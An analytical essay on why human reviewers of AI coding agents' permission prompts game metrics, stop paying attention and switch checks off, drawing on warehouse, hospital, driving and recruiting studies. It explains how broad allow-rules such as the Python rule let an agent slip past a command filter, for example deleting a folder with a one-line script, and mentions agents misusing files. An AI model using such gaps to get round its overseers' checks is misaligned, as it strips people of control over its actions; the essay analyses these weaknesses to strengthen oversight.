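Gaming probably also does more damage in review than in a warehouse, because it is harder to notice. The stower with ten books still has to put them somewhere after scanning them, and if he leaves them on the floor, somebody will trip over them. When a reviewer approves an action without reading it, the record looks the same as it would after a careful review.

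The likely forms of gaming depend on what the employer measures:

- **Items per hour.** Reviewers will choose easy cases where the queue lets them skip, return or reassign an item. If a simple file edit takes ten seconds to check and a long script five minutes, one script costs as much as thirty edits. The scripts then pass from reviewer to reviewer, like the bad picking routes, until someone who can't refuse them gets them late in the day.
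- **Agreement with an auditor.** Reviewers will give the answer they expect the auditor to give. When most items are harmless, that answer is "approve".
- **Time spent on each item.** A minimum viewing time invites people to open the item, do something else and return when the button becomes active. This is the menu-screen trick in reverse, since the reviewer wants the clock to run.
- **Written reasons.** Reviewers will have an AI system read the item and write the explanation.

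A little arithmetic shows how badly the agreement measure can mislead. Suppose that 2 of every 100 actions are harmful and that the auditor is always right. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with the auditor 98% of the time and has a catch rate of zero. A careful reviewer stops 80% of the harmful actions but also wrongly blocks 3% of the harmless ones. The careful reviewer's agreement is

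0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.967

or about 96.7%, which is lower than the score for approving everything. If the employer ranks its staff by agreement, it will reward the wrong person. Seeded tests would expose the difference, at least until reviewers learn to recognise the planted items.

An employer may hear no complaints about any of this, because a reviewer who takes pride in a 98% score has little reason to point out that it measures the wrong thing. Burawoy's argument about consent would apply to review in this way.

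### Content moderators and data workers

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, are already judged by how often others agree with them. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes a site in Phoenix where contractors moderated posts for Facebook. Their target was 95% accuracy, measured by how often an auditor who re-examined a sample of their decisions reached the same answer. A moderator could protect the score by judging well, but also by guessing the expected answer or, more crudely, by pressing the auditor to reverse a mark. One former auditor told Newton that moderators had threatened him in the car park over his decisions.

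Newton interviewed about a dozen current and former employees at one site, so the article can't show how common such pressure was. Some of the moderators may also have been right about the posts. And agreement is a more reasonable goal in moderation than in agent review, because a platform wants moderators to treat the same post alike. In agent review, agreement doesn't help if both reviewers wrongly approve the deletion of a database.

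In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. The sample was small, and the task was nearly ideal for a chatbot. But the result was an early sign that people hired to do human work would pass it to a machine when payment depended only on handing in a text.

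A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when they received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use one and making it more awkward to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. The account of gaming above would predict that the second measure helps, because it increases the effort that gaming takes. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. Language models have since become much better and more widely used, so none of these figures is a good estimate for today.

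These people were doing writing tasks, whereas most reviewers of agents mainly approve or reject actions. Clicking "approve" is faster than pasting a command into a chatbot, so a reviewer who only has to click has little reason to use one. If the employer demands a written reason for each decision to make reviewers pay attention, they have more reason to delegate the work to a chatbot. The employer may then receive fluent explanations of actions that no person has examined. If the chatbot is the same model as the agent, or a close relative, it may also miss the same problems, and the employer will believe that it has an independent human check.

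The evidence for the predictions about timers and easy cases is weaker. It comes from the warehouse workers' tricks and the drivers who turned down short rides, and both groups had much more to gain from each shortcut than a salaried reviewer would.

### Tricks that repair a bad task

Some gaming is harmless, and some improves on the official procedure. Shelving ten identical books in one pile is a better way to shelve books, and it looks like cheating only because of how the work is measured. Several of the other warehouse tricks make up for faults in the system. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that the rate counts their breaks against them and that a stopped conveyor belt can be recorded as workers missing their targets. A worker who then inflates the rate by a similar amount arguably makes it more accurate.

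In the follow-up study of crowd workers, summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information when the researchers asked people not to use language models. Workers who ignored the request may have done a better job for a customer who wanted good summaries, but they ruined the data for a researcher who wanted to know how people summarise. Whether a trick does harm depends on what the work is for, and the person setting the task often hasn't said.

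A fair test of a trick is whether the work the measure stands for still gets done. The pile of books passes this test, but logging out to escape a bad route fails because a colleague then has to walk it. Letting a friend scan an item during a bathroom break falsifies a record, though it is hard to name anyone it harms.

A person reviewing an agent's requests can use the same shortcut as the stower with his ten identical books. If the agent asks forty times to read files in the same project folder, the reviewer loses very little by checking the pattern once and approving the rest together, and could spend the time saved on the one request that deletes something. An employer that punished the reviewer for seeming too fast would make the review worse. But the shortcut depends on the items being identical, which the stower can see. Two delete commands that differ by a few characters can look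 the same at a glance, even if one clears a temporary folder and the other clears the folder with the customer records.

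## Why reviewers stop paying attention

Reviewers paid by the item can earn more by skipping the reading. Many developers who review their own agents' work stop reading too, even though they have no quota to beat. Research on radar operators, baggage screeners and recruiters points to three causes. Attention declines the longer people keep watch. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even at the start of a session. They also put in less effort when the machine they are checking is usually right.

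The three causes need different remedies, even though they usually occur together and are easily grouped as fatigue. A rest break may restore attention that has declined over an hour, but the reviewer still has good reason afterwards to expect the next command to be harmless.

### Keeping watch for a long time

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why British aircrews were missing German submarines on their radar screens. In his laboratory version of the job, observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count it among the most robust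 findings in cognitive psychology, though researchers still disagree about its cause after more than 75 years.

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) review the competing explanations in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. According to overload theories, watching is hard work and drains a limited mental resource. According to underload theories, it is too dull to occupy the mind, so the mind wanders. In opportunity-cost models, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing, without necessarily being aware of it. The opportunity-cost explanation fits developers at permission prompts well, since they usually have a more interesting problem open in another window.

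The steep early drop is a group average, and individuals often follow a different course. In one mammography study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall over time, perhaps because so much depended on it. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline is largely a product of laboratories, where an experimenter forces people to stare at something they don't care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that researchers have found similar declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in military surveillance.

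Hancock's objection is partly valid for permission prompts, because answering them is not much like watching a clock hand. The agent waits for an answer, so the reviewer sets the pace, and people pay attention better when they control the pace. Mackworth's result should apply more directly to someone who watches a live feed of an agent's actions for a whole shift, or works through a queue of other people's prompts at a speed the employer sets.

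### Looking for something rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that rarity alone makes people miss more targets when they search images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same low-prevalence effect with mammograms, baggage scans and road hazards.

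Reviewers seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell targets from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person needs before saying "target"). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was not reliably smaller among radiologists and security officers than among novices.

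A shifted criterion alone can make a reviewer miss far more harmful commands. In a hypothetical example, each command gives the reviewer an impression of danger, measured on a scale where harmless commands average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If half of all commands are harmful, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by blocking everything above 1, and misses 16% of the harmful ones. If only 1% are harmful, the cutoff that minimizes mistakes rises to about 3.3. The reviewer can still tell the two kinds apart equally well, but now misses 90% of the harmful commands.

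This reviewer is being rational if wrongly blocking a harmless command is as bad as missing a harmful one, but missing a harmful one is usually worse. If it is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off when 1% of commands are harmful goes back to 1. A reviewer of AI agents therefore has to keep blocking commands that will mostly turn out to be harmless, which is annoying and looks like poor judgement to anyone who counts the false alarms.

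How far the laboratory results apply to real reviewers depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some experiments without feedback, the shift disappeared. Developers get a kind of feedback when they approve a command and the work continues. A command that leaks data may look just as successful, so they probably learn that approving is safe. An auditor who reads agents' records but never learns what happened afterwards may be less affected.

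There are other reasons for caution. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which can be a sign that journals preferred striking results. Few experiments used targets rarer than 1 in 100, and harmful agent actions may be much rarer. The change in criterion may also be only part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and used their conclusion as the title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, rare targets and long watches both cause some misses by making people's minds wander.

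The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven manipulations, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also led to more false alarms.

### When the machine is usually right

Neither of these effects requires a machine. A person who checks a machine's work has a further reason to relax, because the machine is probably right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua models this formally, tests the model on recruiters, and argues that a better AI can lead its user to make worse decisions.

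In the model, a job candidate is either good or bad, and p is the probability of a good one. The machine gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and bad ones low, and a number a measures how precise the machine is. At a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a grows the score approaches certainty. By Bayes' rule, a recruiter who sees the score should put the probability that the candidate is good at

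P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can then follow the score or examine the application. A correct decision is worth 1. Examining always reveals the truth, but the effort reduces the recruiter's payoff by C, which is less than a half. So the recruiter examines only when P(good | s) lies between C and 1 − C, where the score leaves enough doubt to justify the effort.

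A more precise machine gives scores that are more often right, but they also leave the recruiter with less doubt, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates. The table shows this for p = 0.5 and C = 0.1.

| Precision a | Machine alone is right | Cases accepted unexamined | Final decisions that are right | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
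| 3 | 87.5% | 59% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 90% | 99.3% | 0.98 |

When the machine improves from 75% to 87.5%, the final decisions get slightly worse. The recruiter is still better off, because the effort saved outweighs the extra mistakes. An employer who cares only about the decisions would prefer the 75% machine.

The result depends on the assumption that examination never fails. Without it, a useless machine no longer leads to perfect decisions, because the recruiter makes mistakes too. Dell'Acqua says that the curve would then be J-shaped instead of U-shaped, but the conflict between precision and effort would remain. However, the assumption greatly affects how much a person's attention is worth, and the experiment suggests that it was far from true of the recruiters.

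### What 181 recruiters did

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform at their usual rates, averaging about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey of adult skills whose participants had taken a maths test, so every decision had a right answer.

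The recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three tools, which their instructions described as right in about 75%, about 85%, or more than 99% of cases. The first 12 résumés were practice with feedback. The main analysis covers the other 32 and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Help given | Tool alone is right | Recruiter's decisions right | Seconds per résumé | Tool's advice followed |
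|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 | – |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| Near-perfect AI | Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

The figures for the groups with AI are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters. Recruiters with the high-quality AI scored about two percentage points higher than recruiters without AI, although that gain was not statistically significant. They scored one point lower than the group with the weaker AI, a gap that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.5). Popular accounts have got these comparisons wrong, including Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The case for a real difference between the two AI groups rests on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's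 stated confidence on a ten-point scale. On that measure, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

The economist Jason Collins draws a quite different lesson in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). Collins points out that the better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, while recruiters who worked with it were right 74% of the time. They overrode it often enough to lose most of its advantage. Recruiters with the weaker AI were about as accurate as that AI alone. For a simple prediction task like this, Collins would remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them attentive.

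Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The recruiters learned about their tool mainly from a short description, and the descriptions differed in several ways. One tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Nobody can tell whether recruiters responded to the percentages or the adjectives. Dell'Acqua's later article *The Cybernetic Teammate* still lists the recruiter study as a 2022 working paper.

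The evidence on effort is stronger, and Collins is more optimistic about it. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer on each résumé than those without AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper's title describes this result badly. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those without AI, so there is little sign that the better tool made people put in less effort. The weaker tool seems instead to have made them put in more, perhaps because they had to reconcile a doubtful second opinion with their own. The extra time fell from about 12 seconds per résumé in the first half of the 32 résumés to about 8 in the second.

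For agents, the experiment supports only the claim that people look harder at advice they have been told to distrust. It doesn't show that a less accurate agent would make anyone safer. Collins's remedy also doesn't follow for every kind of review. A recruiter judging a thin résumé knew little that the software didn't, but a developer may know that a folder with a dull name holds the only copy of the customer records, and then a few seconds of attention matter a great deal. Recruiters also saw several mistakes within the hour, because even the better AI was wrong about one time in seven, whereas developers may go for weeks without seeing a harmful command.

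### Eleven hours for one catch

How much reading does it take to stop one harmful command? Say that reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that a careful reader recognises half of the harmful ones. The reader has to get through 2,000 prompts for each catch:

20 seconds × 1,000 ÷ 0.5 = 40,000 seconds

That is about 11 hours. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would have to read each one carefully for 40 working days to stop one bad command.

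Whether reading each command is worthwhile depends on who bears the loss when something goes wrong. If an hour of the developer's time is worth $100, each catch costs about $1,100. A mistake that takes an afternoon to repair costs the developer less than that, so it makes sense to skip the reading and repair the occasional damage. If the same command exposes customers' data and costs the company $50,000, reading it would have been well worth the expense, but the developer who decides whether to read bears only a small part of that loss. Even a conscientious developer can find the value of reading hard to see, because reading interrupts work every few minutes and its benefit is damage that never happens.

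A quick glance can look even more sensible. Suppose a reviewer can spot a tenth of the harmful commands by looking at each command for two seconds. Each catch then takes 20,000 seconds, half as long as before, so the reviewer catches more per hour than a careful reader would. But they also let through 90% of the harmful commands instead of 50%. A reviewer who wants to use their time well will end up glancing, even though the system was probably designed on the assumption that they would read each command.

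Better agents make this worse. If only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, careful reading takes 111 hours per catch. Total harm also falls, so an agent that errs ten times less often is still better. But the reviewer contributes less with every improvement, and the few harmful commands that remain may be the ones that do the most damage.

The numbers here are invented, and the least realistic assumption is that all prompts look equally risky. A reviewer doesn't need 20 seconds to approve a request to list the files in a folder. A reviewer who could reliably pick out the riskiest tenth of prompts and read only those would spend about 90% less time per harmful command caught. This strategy works as long as harmful commands look risky at first sight.

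### 143 catches among 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment is the most direct test so far of how people handle a rare dangerous prompt. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command that the vendor had put into their session, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. An automated checker blocked far more of the same commands.

The fall in the catch rate from about 17% to about 5% over a session fits all three causes. By the fiftieth prompt, testers had worked for longer, had seen more harmless commands and had more reason to trust the agent, so the experiment can't separate the causes. If testers stayed equally good at recognising danger and equally willing to stop it, the fall means they examined about 70% fewer of the dangerous prompts.

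Part of the drop may come from differences between testers rather than fading attention. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, or at least different sessions. A tester who approves everything in half a second will reach 50 prompts sooner than one who reads them. The late group may therefore contain more fast clickers, unless the vendor set the timing and the length of sessions at random, which Anthropic's announcement does not report.

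The testers' low initial catch rate is more striking than its later decline. They let through about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before prompts could have worn them out. Approval fatigue is real, but preventing it would have stopped only a small share of these commands. Some testers may never have read prompts carefully, in this study or elsewhere, and others may have read the command without understanding it.

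The setting gives several reasons to doubt that the same figure holds for ordinary work:

- The code wasn't the testers' own, and some of them may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. The vendor changed only the text on the screen, so approval never ran the dangerous command.
- They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. This probably made them more careful than usual, or else more eager to finish the coding task that they thought was the test.
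- It isn't clear how well they could judge a command. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while a chart caption that Willison reproduces calls them paid developers.
- Anthropic had its own replacement for the prompts to promote, and its announcement describes the planted commands only as "clearly dangerous".

The first point, the strongest of the four, suggests that developers do better with their own code, though how much better is unknown. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, more than half would still get through. The company's interest is a reason to want an independent repetition, but it doesn't discredit a simple count of who pressed approve.

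It would help to know what share of harmless prompts testers refused. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the 143 had noticed the danger or included some people who refused prompts fairly often for other reasons. That figure would also show whether the late testers had raised their criterion for refusing or had stopped looking.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate in everyday use as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate can't show whether users reviewed a request before approving it.

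If one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful command, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts, so 97% is low by comparison. But two reviewers who both approve 97% could catch very different shares of the harmful commands. One refuses 3% of prompts at random, without reading them, and so stops 3% of the harmful commands. The other stops every harmful command and also refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task or is about to run a slow test.

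For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, which shows that the same product can get users to push back. But a developer may reject a perfectly safe plan over taste, scope or priorities, while most shell commands give them nothing to disagree with. Users may therefore reject plans thirteen times as often without paying thirteen times as much attention.

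Changes in the approval rate over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier engineering post put the rate at 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users had become less careful, that the agent had improved, or that the mix of prompts had changed as people altered their settings. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the approved commands were harmful. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence about attention than millions of ordinary approvals because the researchers knew which commands were harmful.

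### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, had recordings from inside and outside the car, so it could reconstruct in unusual detail what a reviewer did.

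According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

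The driver was the car's most important safeguard, and the automation relied on her more than she may have realised. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. When it identified an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in that delay to prevent hard stops on false alarms. It gave the driver time to take over, but nothing alerted her to the hazard until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off while Uber's system was driving.

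The length of the watch explains little of the operator's inattention. She had been on the road for 39 minutes, but her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, and she had put the phone in place before setting off. More likely, she had learned to expect that nothing would happen. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB's report also connects reliability with inattention. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting the failures of a system that seldom fails, and concludes that humans are very poor at this kind of monitoring.

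Uber had other evidence that its drivers were not watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them using their phones in breach of company policy and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras that faced the drivers, and there is no sign that anyone had checked those of the driver in the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A new tablet had made it easier to take notes on the system's behaviour, so one person could both monitor the car and take notes, and Uber could run more cars. The second person had been able to watch the road too, and had probably discouraged the driver from watching television.

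The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes on human factors, objects to this ranking. He argues that so many uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the board had no good reason to name the driver as the cause.

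Green is right that Uber should have expected inattention, and the 18 drivers with phones are better evidence for this than any laboratory study. But "inevitable" is too strong a word for what this driver did. Having a television show on before the car reaches the road is different from losing focus after 73 dull trips. The difference matters less for designing a safeguard than for assigning blame, since a driver distracted in either way would not have seen the woman in time.

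When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. An employer could give people who review agents similar breaks, and perhaps a second reviewer. The camera would help less, because a developer who approves a command without reading it is usually looking straight at the screen.

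## Switching off or bypassing the check

A developer who no longer reads permission prompts gains little by continuing to answer them. Claude Code and similar tools let users approve a type of command in advance or switch the prompts off altogether. Both workarounds lower P(shown), the first factor in the review chain.

Someone who uses a workaround skips a step without faking its result. A nurse who gives a drug without scanning it, and enters "barcode torn" as the reason, has skipped a check but left an honest record. The tricks that warehouse workers use against productivity measures differ because they create false records. A picker who scans a printed barcode at her cart makes the software record a trip to the shelf that she never made.

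### Barcode checks in five hospitals

In hospitals with barcode systems, nurses are supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging before giving the drug. The software compares both with the prescription and raises an alert if the patient, drug, dose or time looks wrong. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses at five US hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, made 62 structured observations, interviewed staff, attended meetings and took part in one hospital's analysis of what could go wrong. They also examined a month of computer records from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

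They found 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, nurses left out a step, such as scanning the wristband or checking the drug's name by eye. In another, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the remaining seven, they added or changed a step, for example by muting alarms so that patients could sleep, or by taking the scanner to the bedside and leaving the computer in the corridor, where they couldn't see its warnings. Some hospitals required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but that nurse sometimes did so without looking. A second reviewer assigned to check an agent's riskiest actions could also approve them without looking.

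The best-known workaround is to scan spare copies of patients' wristbands. Staff stuck the copies to doorjambs, carts and clipboards, or wore several at once on a sleeve. A scanned copy passes the check even if the nurse is at the wrong bed. This workaround fakes a result, much as the picker's printed barcodes do, so the line between gaming and bypassing is not always clear. But the nurse has no score to raise and is mostly trying to get the drug to the patient.

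Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some barcodes and made them unreadable. The pharmacy might also send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40 mg one.

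Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and 4.2% of the patients, meaning they recorded a drug as given without a confirming scan. These figures include barcodes that the scanner couldn't read, so they are not the rate at which nurses ignored alarms. In about three quarters of the drug overrides, nurses said the barcode would not scan. For patient overrides, the most common reason was a missing or unreadable wristband.

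These records point to faulty equipment much more than to careless nurses, but they rely on the nurses' own explanations. "Would not scan" is easier to enter than "I was in a hurry", and nurses attributed only 35 drug overrides in the month to scanning being slower or harder than the alternative. The evidence about workload comes mostly from interviews, in which nurses said short staffing left them no time to scan. The records also miss some workarounds, because scanning a wristband attached to a doorjamb looks like a normal check.

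The barcode check did catch mistakes. In a later year at the same four hospitals, nurses apparently changed the drug or the patient in response to 23,828 alerts, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Nurses overrode the system in the earlier period roughly twenty times as often as alerts led to these changes in the later one. The study did not measure harm, so it can't show how many errors the workarounds caused.

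Telling nurses to follow the rules would not have fixed equipment problems such as faulty batteries. Koppel and colleagues recommend making the official procedure easier than the workaround, and they report that changes to the software and to hospital policies reduced several workarounds. A later review of interview and observation studies, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists unusable barcodes, interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work among the obstacles.

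### Avoiding a customer's rating

Gig workers also bypass checks on their own work. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* combines Cameron and Rahman's studies of a ride-hailing company and a platform for freelancers, drawing on more than 180 interviews, messages from 200 freelance projects, and the researchers' own experience as workers and customers. On both platforms, customers rate workers, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide who gets more work.

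Workers had the most freedom to avoid bad ratings before a job began. Drivers phoned passengers, supposedly to confirm the pickup point, and cancelled if the passenger sounded likely to leave a bad rating. Some avoided the cancellation penalty by persuading the passenger to cancel. Once the job was under way, the customer was watching, so workers needed the customer to cooperate or not notice. A driver who had annoyed a passenger could prevent a rating by cancelling the ride shortly before the destination. One freelancer cancelled a project for the same reason, giving up the pay for 20 hours of work. After the job, workers could do little except give the customer a bad rating in return or file a dispute they expected to lose.

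Some of this is gaming, as when freelancers split one project into several contracts to collect several five-star ratings. But drivers who cancel a ride partway through to avoid a rating system they consider unfair receive no rating at all, and they give up part of the fare and the company's insurance for the rest of the trip.

In *Algorithmic Management and Algorithmic Competencies*, Jarrahi and Sutherland (2019) found that freelancers on Upwork learn how the platform's automated features work and use that knowledge to work around the algorithm or manipulate it. Developers can bypass permission prompts without such knowledge, because the prompts usually offer a "don't ask again" option.

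### When people bypass a check

The hospital and platform studies suggest that people are most likely to bypass a check that interrupts their main task, rarely finds anything and is easy to avoid, especially if colleagues or managers tolerate the bypassing. Nurses had to stop and find a working scanner, and more than 99% of scans changed nothing. Typing a reason was enough to get past the software. Hospital committees routinely discussed the workarounds, and Koppel and colleagues suspect that staff had come to see some of them as best practice. On the platforms, workers assumed that nobody monitored their calls and messages.

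These conditions are inferred from places where researchers were already looking for workarounds or resistance, so one may matter much more than the rest.

Permission prompts meet all four. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee, who sometimes goes straight to bypassing prompts, said they defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most prompts are for harmless commands, and switching prompts off takes a keystroke or a line in a settings file. Developers also advise each other to do this. The blog post *Stop asking me* (2026) describes trying eighty command patterns, then replacing them with a rule that allowed every shell command, and recommends that setup to readers.

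Of the survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 22% refused to give the agent blanket permission and preferred it to ask each time. About 21% said they approve requests by default.

### What one rule allows

In Claude Code, an allow-rule names commands that the agent may run without asking. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows every shell command that starts with the word "python". `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and the brackets contain the pattern that a command has to match. According to Anthropic's documentation, `:*` at the end of a pattern means the same as a space and an asterisk, and the asterisk stands for any text.

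| Rule | What the agent can run without asking |
|---|---|
| `Bash(npm test *)` | The project's tests, with any options |
| `Bash(git *)` | Every command of the version-control program git, including ones that discard unsaved work |
| `Bash(python:*)` | Any program written in Python |
| `Bash(*)` | Any shell command |

The Python rule looks much narrower than the last one, and a developer who writes it may only be thinking of a script that draws charts. But Python is a general-purpose language, and the agent can write the program itself. This command, for instance, deletes a folder and everything in it:

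`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('customer_records')"`

A separate rule that forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would not stop it, because filters check the text of a command and many different commands have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness repeatedly among the 290 public reports it analysed of coding agents misusing files. Even the rule for tests is broader than it looks, since an agent that can edit the project can change what its tests do.

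Rules that bypass a check also last, unlike the workarounds that *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* defines as "informal temporary practices". If a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that normally applies to all future sessions in that project. A team can also share its permission settings with every developer who works on the code, so a choice one person made out of impatience could keep someone else from seeing hundreds of later prompts.

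### Settings files in June 2026

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which the company considers essentially equivalent in practice. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off.

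These figures fit the prediction that people will bypass a check like this one, but some are easy to misread. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written an extremely broad one. If they are shares of only the people with rules, about a quarter of users had written an extremely broad one. The 62% includes both developers who once stopped the prompts for `npm test` and developers who turned off every prompt.

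The 25% figure is the clearest sign of bypassing, but it is a share of sessions, so heavy users weigh more. Anthropic's documentation says to use the bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container or virtual machine, where the agent can't cause damage. The figure includes an unknown number of people who were following those instructions. All the figures predate the switch to an automated check in August 2026.

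The effect on the catch rate can still be large. Suppose that harmful commands are spread evenly across sessions and that a quarter of sessions have no prompts. Even a perfect reviewer could then stop at most 75% of them. If users caught 13.6% of the harmful commands they were shown, as Anthropic's testers did, the overall rate would be

0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%, before counting the commands that allow-rules let through in the other sessions.

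Developers may also use settings that permit things they say they would refuse. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But an agent with the Python rule can open any file its user can, unless something else restricts it. The survey and the settings data come from different people, so nobody can count how many developers contradict themselves. Some probably don't realise they have granted the access.

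### Engineers at Nuro and Gusto

According to Anthropic's account of its customer Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers there hated answering permission prompts. The company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip permissions altogether. Kai Zhou, a software engineer at Nuro, began building a substitute that sent each action to a small AI model. The model approved the routine 90% of actions and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released its own automated check.

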